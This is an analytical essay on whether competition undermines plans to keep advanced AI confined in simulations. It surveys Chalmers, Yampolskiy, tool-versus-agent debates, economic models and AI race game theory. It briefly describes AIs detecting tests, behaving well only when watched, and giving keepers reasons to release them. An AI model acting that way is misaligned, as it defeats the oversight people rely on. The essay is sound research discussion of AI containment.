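# Competitive incentives to build AI in the real world rather than in restricted simulations

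## The proposal to build AI in simulated worlds, and the objection from competition

Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed building advanced AI first in a simulated world, a computer environment where an AI can act without directly affecting the world outside. Its developers would keep it cut off from people, the internet and machinery while they studied it, and would release it only once they had good reason to think it safe. An old objection is that competition will defeat this plan. Status, money and power go to whoever builds the more capable system, and a confined system is less capable, or at least less useful, than one with access to the real world. On this view, confinement could fail even if the engineering worked perfectly, because developers who want to win will not accept it.

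The proposal is a form of containment, which means limiting what an AI can learn about, reach or affect outside its environment. The problem predates the worry about superintelligent machines. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces it to Butler Lampson, who was concerned about data leaks and asked in 1973 how to run a program so that it could pass information only to its caller. The philosopher David Chalmers presented the best-known version of the idea for AI, first in a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 and then in a journal article.

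### The leakproof singularity

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could do the same, and so on, until machines were soon far more intelligent than humans. Chalmers distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and from AI++, or superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then asks what constraints might make this intelligence explosion end well. They can be internal, concerning the system's own values and abilities, or external, concerning its relations with people. Building AI in a simulated world is an external constraint.

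Chalmers argues for building AI in virtual worlds because an embodied AI, acting in the same physical environment as people, might compete with them for space and energy and could physically harm them. Designers could limit its strength and its need for resources, but he thinks it makes sense to look for a way to avoid sharing an environment at all. In a virtual world, the AI can act freely, and its makers can watch how it behaves in many different settings before they decide whether to give it access to their own world.

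Chalmers calls the ideal version the leakproof singularity. In this version, AI comes into being in a virtual world from which nothing leaks out and into which little information leaks. The designers write the laws of that world so that no action inside it leads outside. He calls this rule "no red pills", after the pill that frees people from a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. Many generations of improved systems could succeed one another in the virtual world before any affected ours.

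Chalmers calls the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal. An AI that had no effect on people would be pointless, and information leaks out of a virtual world as soon as people observe it. The people who run the world can also open it whenever they choose, and an AI that knows about them can give them reasons to. So information must not leak in either, which rules out conversation with the system and access to human texts. He expects even these restrictions to fail against a superintelligence.

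He still recommends approximating it. With AI and AI+, he thinks people can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which they observe the systems without giving them control over anything, and he judges this almost certainly safer than building embodied AI. A footnote summarizes his advice in seven maxims, including to create AI in virtual worlds, avoid red pills, minimize input and go slow. (Later writers use the word "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.) David Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, a blog report by an audience member, recorded a stricter rule on input from the talk, "no external input".

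### What confinement would cost

Chalmers acknowledges that confining AI to a simulated world may limit any intelligence explosion there. The computer that runs the world caps the speed and capacity of everything in it, so the AIs inside can improve themselves only up to a limit. Simulating something like an entire physical world would take enormous processing power. A less demanding design gives the world a simple physics and runs the agents' minds as separate processes, much as existing virtual worlds do, but then the agents cannot find their own "brains" in their environment and have a harder time improving them.

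Chalmers does not much mind this ceiling, since it gives people time to examine early systems. If they dislike what they find, they can leave the systems in isolation, or slow the simulation's clock and work on others. If they like it, they can lower the barriers in steps, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to machines in our world. But a developer with rivals gives up capability, time or revenue by accepting the same ceiling as a precaution.

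Cheaper computing would reduce these costs, but it would not address another drawback that Chalmers mentions briefly, which is that many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on the access to our world that the plan withholds. Later papers raise the same problem. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) accepts that an AI with no outside input could do no targeted harm, but points out that anyone who wants it to tell them about the real world has to give it information about that world. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes complete isolation, for example in a metal enclosure that blocks signals, as an extreme that forgoes the technology's enormous potential benefits.

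Whether confinement also makes an AI less intelligent is more contentious. In 2009 Chalmers thought simulation was the most promising way to get advanced AI. By Wood's account he favored simulated evolution over direct programming and learning, and Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) also reported that he wanted to evolve AI by planting programs in a simulation. Two days after the talk Martin Budden, a reader of Wood's blog, objected that intelligence would evolve faster in contact with people and the real world. The AI researcher Francis Heylighen, who regards the brain as inseparable from its surroundings, made a related point in a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's overview of the symposium, reports his view that an AI in a virtual environment would have "greatly diminished capacity". Chalmers's general answer to worries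 about embodiment and culture was that a simulation can include a body and a society too, though this takes more computing. The remaining engineering question is how good a simulated world has to be and what resources it takes to make one.

### Where competition comes in

Chalmers's 2010 paper discusses competition in one sentence of its main text. He writes that some constraints could slow the path to AI or reduce its impact, and that to the extent that financial, intellectual or military competition drives the work, it may tend to lead developers to ignore those constraints. He means constraints of every kind, on both an AI's values and its surroundings. He then largely sets the practical problem aside to ask which constraints would be beneficial in principle.

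In a footnote, Chalmers describes discussing these matters with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Someone asked whether the United States government might prevent the creation of AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only raise the chances that a foreign power got there first. From the government's standpoint, American AI+ would be risky, but Chinese AI+ (Chalmers's example) would be far riskier. A conversation at one academy is weak evidence of what governments do, and it concerned a ban, which is a much bigger sacrifice than a period of confinement. The reasoning applies to confinement only to the extent that confinement delays AI or makes it less useful militarily.

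The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. One of them, Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), discussed the leakproof singularity in detail and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which might delay harm while still allowing humanity to benefit from superintelligence. Yampolskiy was stricter than Chalmers, holding that the AI should never be let out, even if people have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers doubted this in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He wrote that as technology progresses, it is probably inevitable that someone will produce an unconfined AI+, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign. His argument uses the existence of other developers to justify releasing a system that has been well tested, so it doesn't count against testing the system first.

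The same reply makes the point more sharply against a different proposal. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, suggested building a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers to hold off further development until people understood it better. Chalmers answered that such a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time one exists at a given level, an ordinary system will exist at the next level up. One rogue project could undo the scheme. He thought only an enormous amount of coordination might avoid this, and he was far from sure that it was feasible. Applied to a carefully confined AI instead of a nanny, this is very nearly the objection from competition, because the precaution slows the project that adopts it but not its rivals.

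None of the other contributors seems to have developed the objection from competition. Chalmers counted only three of the 26 papers as dealing mainly with how to handle an intelligence explosion, and neither he nor Awret mentions one that argues from rivalry between developers. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) does predict competition for computing resources, but among AIs inside a virtual world.

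Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) later stated the objection more fully in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling machines of human level or above. They note that external constraints make an AI less useful, because a free one "could serve its creators more effectively", and infer that universal adoption of such constraints is therefore less likely. Owners of a system that only answers questions would be constantly tempted to let it act. Trading algorithms were already making decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for human approval, and the United States military was moving its operators from approving each action by a robot to supervising the robot. Where stakes are high, opponents are active and speed matters, Sotala and Yampolskiy expect an arms race in which each side has little choice but to hand over more control. They also cite the economist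 James Miller's argument that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, since each reasons that somebody else might take the risk first.

Some of the pressures they list are not competitive. A dying person might free a dangerous AI for a small chance of being saved, and some designers might think it wrong to confine an advanced mind. They still suggest developing off-the-shelf confinement software that is cheap and easy enough that even careless projects would use it, although they worry that it could create a false sense of security.

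### The objection in four premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI with access to the real world is more capable, or more useful, than one confined to a simulation.
2. Status, money and power go to the developers with the more capable or useful systems.
3. Developers follow those rewards when the rewards conflict with caution.
4. One developer's restraint does not bind the others.

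Therefore some developer will build or release an unconfined system before anyone has shown it to be safe, whatever the more careful developers do.

The argument requires only one greedy or reckless developer that the others cannot stop. This is Chalmers's "someone will", and it becomes more plausible as the number of capable developers grows. The stronger conclusion that almost nobody will confine their systems requires the claim about motives to be true of nearly all developers. The premise about restraint applies to voluntary restrictions, since an enforced law or treaty would bind the other developers too. Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation partly for this reason, but they point out that a single nation's refusal might be enough to wreck it.

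The strength of the objection also depends on what people use the simulation for. They might build an AI there, so that it evolves or learns inside the virtual world. One method is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. They might build it elsewhere and only test it in simulation. Or they might use it there permanently and take out only its results. Testing adds a delay and the expense of running the tests. Building an AI in simulation is a greater disadvantage if it learns the wrong lessons there, and engineers call the resulting loss of performance in the real world the sim-to-real gap. Permanent confinement gives up every benefit that depends on direct action, so competition threatens Yampolskiy's rule far more than Chalmers's staged release.

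Containment is in any case a matter of degree. Yampolskiy has ranked levels of communication with an AI, from none to unrestricted, and recommends something in between. A rough scale for whole systems looks like this:

| Arrangement | What the AI can learn about our world | How it can affect our world |
|--|--|--|
| Sealed simulation that nobody observes | Only what its design gives away | Not in any useful way |
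| Simulation that people observe | Very little | Through what observers see and then do |
| Tool AI, which only gives information or advice | Whatever its makers and users supply | Through people who act on the advice |
| Agent, which takes actions on its own, in a closed-off computer | Whatever its makers let through | Through work that people take out and use |
| Agent on the open internet | Almost anything online | Directly, through software and messages |
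| AI in control of robots or other machines | Also what its sensors pick up | Directly and physically |

Current AI can know much about the world without having much power over it. Developers train language models on huge quantities of human writing, so even a model with no internet connection or tools may know a great deal about people. Chalmers warned in 2010 that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology. By his standard, training a model this way breaks the rule of minimal input before anyone decides whether to release it. The online essay *A way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier* adds that internet text can teach an AI that it is an AI and that its makers would shut it down if it failed their safety tests. Such knowledge also weakens testing in simulation. According to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the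 website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs can already tell in many circumstances that they are being tested.

A developer who kept to the original rule would have to do without human text, a far larger sacrifice than the computing costs Chalmers had in mind. The researcher Jacob Cannell has proposed simulations whose inhabitants never learn of our world. Developers may have trained models on text simply because it worked, without ever considering a sealed simulation, so the spread of these models does not show that competition defeated the rule.

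Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Measurements of the sim-to-real gap and the long-running argument over whether agents will outcompete tool AI bear on the claim that real-world systems are more capable. Sales, investment and release decisions can show whether rewards go to the more capable or less restricted system. The most direct evidence about motives is what developers did when caution put them at a disadvantage, including whether they kept written promises. Laboratory experiments can supplement it. Histories of other technologies and mathematical models of races bear on whether restraint spreads. In a race, developers gain from being ahead of one another and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The models usually assume that rewards go to the leader and that developers pursue those rewards, so they cannot also serve as evidence for those premises. The market evidence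 is also biased, because a system that a developer quietly keeps confined produces no launch or revenue to count.

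## Arguments about whether a confined system can compete

Most of the argument over the first premise, that access to the real world makes an AI more capable or useful, has been about the narrower question of whether an AI that only gives advice can keep up with one that acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the advice-only kind in 2012. He criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making superintelligent AI safe, for assuming that any such AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his critique, describes the alternative, which he called tool AI.

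Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky splits the work of any such program into two steps. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. The tool then reports that action, its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers who can separate the two steps can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run this way, and that a tool with human-level intelligence would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

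Some people had already told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun one another. He didn't try to refute this. He answered that anyone who released an agent for that reason would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and would be unlikely to apply the Singularity Institute's theories of safe goals, which would slow the project down just as testing would. He thought the world needed security measures to stop such people. This is a good reply to the Singularity Institute, but it doesn't help a developer who restrains itself voluntarily, because it depends on somebody enforcing the restraint on everyone else.

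His two-step design also makes the restraint easy to abandon, because a developer with a working tool only has to replace the instruction to report with an instruction to execute. Readers of the repost noticed this, and one listed autopilots and guided missiles among cases where people had already let computers act because computers did the job better.

Tool AI is confined in nearly the opposite way to the inhabitants of Chalmers's virtual world, who act freely but know almost nothing about our world. An argument against one kind of confinement may therefore not apply to the other.

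### People slow the loop

Gwern (2016), a pseudonymous independent researcher, replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents outcompete tools for two reasons. They are worth more because they don't wait for people, and they become more intelligent because they choose what to learn from.

The argument about waiting uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. Suppose human approval takes a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, and a better AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

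1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

This never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so *h* is one half. The firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, no matter how good the algorithm gets.

The incentive to remove the overseer grows as the AI improves. Take a decision that needs ten seconds, five for the machine and five for the person:

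| Speed of the machine | Time with approval | Time without approval | Speedup from dropping approval |
|--|--|--|--|
| As now | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 101 times |

A firm might accept an unsupervised AI that was worse in other respects for a gain like the one in the last row. Gwern adds that overseers can eventually worsen results as well as delay them. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human players at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked among the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

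The size of this advantage varies a lot between industries. It matters most when the fastest decision wins, as in trading or air combat. In Gwern's own example of drug development, an AI proposes compounds and doctors run the trials. Those trials take years, so by the same formula, dropping a week of human review would save almost nothing. Some firms can also handle more decisions by hiring more reviewers to work in parallel, or by having reviewers check only a sample. This costs money, and each review still takes as long.

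An AI that acts inside a simulation needs nobody's approval there and can run as fast as the computer allows. The delay arises when people inspect its output before they use it, so the argument does not count against simulation itself.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that an agent would beat a tool even at answering questions, because a system that decides what to study learns more than one that receives a fixed set of examples.

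Gwern cites theoretical results on active learning, in which a system chooses the examples it wants labeled. In the textbook case, a learner must find the point on a line that separates two classes. With randomly drawn examples, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the point within a small error ε. A learner that picks its own examples can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For a precision of one part in a thousand, that is about ten examples instead of a thousand. Practical gains are usually much smaller. In experimental design, Gwern puts the possible improvement over naive methods at 50 percent or more.

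An agent that chooses its own actions can also fill gaps in its data. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a program that only imitates them never learns what to do after one. A robot arm that moved at random would hardly ever grip anything, so a system trained on records of those movements would have almost no successes to learn from. An agent controlling the arm can try a promising movement, improve on it and try again. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then played against itself and, according to Gwern, went from professional to superhuman strength.

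But AlphaGo and the Atari-playing programs that Gwern also mentions did all this inside simulated games. Most of the actions on his list don't require contact with the outside world either. A network on a sealed computer can choose which parts of its input to attend to, how long to compute, which stored examples to train on, and even how to redesign itself. His argument about learning therefore favors agents over tools but doesn't show that the agents need the real world. If anything, it supports Chalmers, who wanted his virtual creatures to act freely.

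Real-world access gives an AI an advantage only where developers can neither simulate what it has to learn nor supply it from stored data. Go is easy to simulate because a computer can reproduce its rules exactly, but human behavior is harder. Gwern reports that YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning, and that a lead researcher called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system did better because it accounted for how recommendations changed what people watched later. A system trained in simulation could have learned to do this only if the simulated viewers had responded as real ones do. How much performance developers lose when a simulation is imperfect has to be measured, and many of the measurements come from robotics.

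### What the superset argument proves

Gwern offers a short argument that he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it then behaves as a tool. So everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If *T* is the set of strategies available to the tool, *A* the larger set available to the agent, and *V* the value of a strategy, then

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

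The agent does as well as the tool on tasks where taking actions doesn't help, and better on tasks where it does. By the same reasoning, a system with internet access does at least as well as a confined one, since it doesn't have to use that access.

This is mathematically correct, but it concerns the best strategy in each set, whereas developers deploy whatever strategy their training finds with the time, data and computing power they have. In stating the proof, Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. Elsewhere he concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. He claims that agents win in the long run, but a developer in a close race may not have that long and might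 do better with the simpler system.

The proof also assumes that extra options have no downside. A system with access to a company's bank account can lose the company's money, and outsiders can attack or trick it. The company may have good reason to pay more for a system that cannot make payments. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

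The proof shows only that agents are at least as good as tools, so, as Gwern notes, someone could accept it and still think that the two are equally intelligent. Confined systems would lose to competitors only if the difference were large enough for customers, investors or armies to care about, and the proof does not establish how large it is.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's reading list, takes the opposite view of the economics. Gwern summarizes it as arguing that tools for narrow purposes will win despite the benefits of agency. He counters with a quote from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a modern economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the job was done. Bostrom's objection works well against a collection of narrow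 programs, but it has less force against a single general model that people use as a tool.

### Prediction does most of the work

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave Gwern a different reply. He agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. But he thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a very large model to predict static data, such as a fixed collection of text. He sees tools and agents more as specialists than as competitors, because most of the intelligence comes from the predictor and developers add a thin layer to turn it into an assistant or an agent. He estimated that 99.9 percent of the computation for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had gone into building the predictor.

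That share describes an older generation of models. Developers have since put much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, as one would expect from Gwern's argument. A weaker form of Barak's general point holds, because developers still start by training a model on a huge quantity of text and build the rest on top of it.

If he is right, a developer can cut off a model's connections during most of its training and lose very little, because the developer already has the data. This supports the case for tools and for agents on closed-off computers, but not for Chalmers's sealed world, which would have to exclude the human text.

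A thin layer is also quick to add. If the predictor accounts for nearly all the expense, a company that sells a tool has already paid for most of an agent, and so have its rivals. Gwern later wrote in a note to his essay that he had thought the danger of tools behaving like agents was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents whether or not their makers want them to. It adds that the makers do want this, because users ask for agents and investors are excited about them. Even if Barak is right about where the intelligence comes from, developers may still have strong commercial reasons to add the agent.

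### Testing minds in sealed societies

Jacob Cannell thinks a sealed simulation could keep up with the competition while keeping its inhabitants ignorant of our world. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes raising human-level AIs in invented worlds with roughly ancient or medieval technology, where magic takes the place of advanced science. The AIs would cooperate and compete with each other. In the most elaborate tests, one of them would gain great power and have to choose between saving the others and ruling them. Human judges would watch and score how altruistic each AI was, but the AIs would never learn about the judges or the scores, and would have no word for computation.

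These simulated AIs are meant for testing designs for minds, not for doing useful work. Cannell says that an agent's knowledge limits what it can do, and that a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might become a Plato but would more likely become a farmer. Once a design has proved both intelligent and altruistic in many simulated worlds, its developers train a new copy outside the simulation, with access to modern knowledge. If this works, the first premise is much weaker, because the new copy has to compete but the confined system does not.

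Cannell estimates that the precaution could be cheap. A project that needs *N* training runs without it would need *N* + 1 with it, because the final run would be repeated outside the simulation. He assumes that a project spends most of its money on salaries and exploratory runs, and that simulating the world costs little compared with running the minds inside it. If a project makes twenty runs of equal size, the extra run adds 5 percent to the cost of the runs. But if the final run accounts for half the training budget, repeating it adds 50 percent. The extra run also takes time, which may matter more than money to a developer in a race.

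Cannell expects competition to help, arguing that progress in computer vision, speech and games came from researchers competing on shared benchmarks. If simulated worlds became the benchmarks for altruism, developers could safely improve their designs there, "guided by market incentives". He compares this to how engineers already test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation.

Simulations of nuclear weapons draw on decades of data from real explosions, and carmakers still drive prototypes on roads. Nobody has comparable data on AIs more capable than people, which weakens the comparison. Cannell's method also needs a design that was altruistic in a fantasy world to remain altruistic after it has read the internet. This is a form of the sim-to-real gap that concerns character instead of skill. Developers would also gain a market advantage from a high altruism score only if customers cared about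 the score or regulators required it, whereas researchers competed on vision benchmarks partly because better computer vision was commercially valuable.

In the discussion of Cannell's proposal, a critic objected that economic incentives would lead developers to give models access to the internet. This had already begun, the critic wrote, since developers were training models on huge amounts of web text and OpenAI had built WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. The critic asked how anyone could prevent it. Cannell replied that training only a language component on the internet was not dangerous in itself, though he found the precedent worrying. If agents with full access to the web reached human level before the simulation approach did, he wrote, "we may be in trouble". But he did not think that the field's heading the wrong way was an argument against trying to change its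 direction, and he hoped that persuasion and better simulations would do so.

Cannell was saying what developers should do, while the critic was predicting what they would do. The critic's prediction has been right so far, since leading developers train on web text and sell agents that browse the live web. That doesn't show that Cannell's method is technically unworkable, because no leading developer has tried it on a large scale.

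### What a whole economy would give up

The arguments so far give little indication of how much money is at stake. Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate this in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND. He simulated two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but cannot replace anyone. In "Agent World", AI systems also do jobs and research by themselves, and companies can add more of these systems by buying more computers.

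Both versions use a standard growth model in which output *Y* depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and labor. In Tool World only people supply labor:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × people)^0.65.

In Agent World, the economy adds AI workers to the human ones:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (people + ω × AI agents))^0.65.

Here ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, which Sytsma varied between 1 and 10. Technology improves faster when more researchers work on it, so agents that do research raise *A* as well. He ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain parameters.

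Agent World grew by an average of 5.8 percent a year and Tool World by 2.0 percent. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, which the report rounds in different places to "three times" and "nearly four times". A few runs with explosive growth raise this average. The median difference in annual growth was 2.6 percentage points, which over twenty years makes an economy only about two-thirds larger. In 2 percent of the runs, Tool World grew faster because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

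Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising because the model is designed so that the size of the human population limits Tool World. He also assumes that the safety problems are solved, that AI can fully substitute for human labor, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or unrest. The model therefore estimates what agents would be worth if confinement were unnecessary. It contains no rival firms or countries, so it cannot show how much one developer would gain by releasing an agent before another developer does.

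Chalmers proposed a temporary period of confinement, and a less prominent calculation by Sytsma is more relevant to that. Sytsma estimates the value of agents being able to start multiplying themselves one year sooner. His median estimate is about 60 percent of a year's output, or roughly 5 percent for each month, so a year of testing that caused an equal delay would cost about as much. But he also finds that safety benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of output would justify forgoing agents entirely until 2045, and he considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a risk of human extinction.

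A society that believed in that risk might therefore choose to wait. An individual developer has less reason to wait, because it would lose its own revenue while the benefit of an avoided catastrophe would go to everybody, including the rivals who didn't wait.

### Release as a safety measure

Some people, including leading developers, reject the assumption behind these arguments, which is that confinement is the cautious choice and developers give it up for gain. They think releasing AI gradually into the real world is safer, because some failures show up only when people use it.

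OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each one, so that people and governments would have time to understand the technology and adapt to it while the stakes were still fairly low. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, and had therefore treated early systems such as its 2019 language model GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It now expected continuous progress, in which developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

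This argument has considerable merit. No test team can think of everything that millions of users will try, including malicious ones. A simulation contains only the problems that its designers put there or that arise from its rules. An AI that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Even Karnofsky wanted to let a tool gather data with less and less human review as experience showed that particular steps worked. Sytsma cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that gradual adoption of a risky technology can be the best policy because it gives society time to learn about the dangers.

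Holding systems back could also make their eventual release more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models used as tools build up planning ability that later agents will be able to exploit. It suggests that, since researchers will make agents anyway, it may be better to have them early, while there is less of this ability to exploit. Confinement could have the same effect. If developers kept increasingly capable systems sealed for ten years and then released them, the public would face very powerful AI without having had any experience with weaker systems.

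The case for gradual release depends on failures being small enough to survive and slow enough to correct. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. The fault showed up in use, but too late for the firm to stay independent. Cannell thinks advanced AI is probably far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that testing it in the only world we have would be deeply unwise. In his 2023 statement, Altman allowed that the balance might shift at some point, for example if releases were accelerating an unsafe race, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. Gradual release is therefore much easier to defend for today's systems than for one that could hide its faults or do irreversible harm. The case is also stronger for controlled steps, such as a small trial with restricted tools, than for giving an agent the open internet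 on its first day.

The objection from competition is hard to assess because a developer that sincerely believes in gradual release and one that is in a race would do many of the same things. Both would release early and often and connect their systems to real users and tools. The racing developer would also have good reason to describe its releases as a safety measure, and its staff might honestly believe it. Early releases and the explanations given for them are therefore poor evidence of a developer's motives.

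The two motives lead to different release decisions when competitive pressure and safety evidence conflict. Under iterative deployment, a developer should time each release according to what it learned from the last one. It should delay after a serious failure even if a competitor is about to take the lead, and it should release in small steps even when far ahead, because it still needs the lessons. In a race, a developer can be expected to release sooner when a competitor announces a launch, even if the announcement contains no new information about safety, and to find delay easier when it has a comfortable lead. The clearest sign of racing would be a developer cutting short tests it had already planned because a rival was about to launch. Learning from users can justify releasing a system before the developer understands it fully, but it doesn't justify skipping those tests because a competitor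 has set a launch date.

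## What mathematical models of AI races show

Researchers have used game theory to examine the claim that one developer's restraint does not bind the others. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The usual solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. All the players may prefer another outcome to the equilibrium, but none of them can reach it alone.

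Suppose two developers each decide whether to confine a new AI for a year of tests or to release it now. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists developer A's payoff first.

| | B confines | B releases |
|--|--|--|
| A confines | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by releasing whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B does not release, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so in the only equilibrium both release and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither released. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of the objection from competition.

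Now suppose that an untested release is so dangerous that releasing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A will then confine its system if it expects B to do so, and release it if it expects B to release. The game has two equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on whether they trust each other. Much of the disagreement between the models is about which of these two games AI development resembles.

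### The basic model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

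A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability lies between 0 and a maximum, μ, which determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops every precaution raises its score by one point. That is enough to overtake almost any other team when μ is 1, but it makes little difference when μ is 20.

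Armstrong and colleagues do not specify the precautions, so *s* can stand for the degree of containment. A developer with *s* near 1 keeps its system in a simulated world until the tests are finished, while one with *s* near 0 connects it to the internet at once.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the equilibrium, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

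- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more, and take more precautions when skill matters more.

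If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, more capable teams are more careful, and the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows every team's capability, only the best team's lead Δ over the second-best matters. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's level *s*. It would then get *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the second team gains by overtaking. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.1 takes a 90 percent risk of disaster.

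These formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The most surprising result is that, in every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team gains most from cutting precautions when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close, and an ignorant team knows neither. At maximum enmity, the risk can also be higher when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. The table doesn't show this, but with two teams and a μ of 4 the risks are 23 percent and 8 percent respectively. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks only if they are weak, and weak teams rarely win.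 When all capabilities are public, two strong teams can find that they are almost level and both drop their precautions.

Adding teams usually increases the risk, which supports the idea that the objection gets stronger as the number of developers grows. But adding teams reduces the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win a crowded race.

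Nobody has measured *e* or μ for real AI developers, so the percentages are illustrations. In the model, teams also choose their precautions only once and cannot react to each other, and the team with the highest score always wins.

### Adding luck

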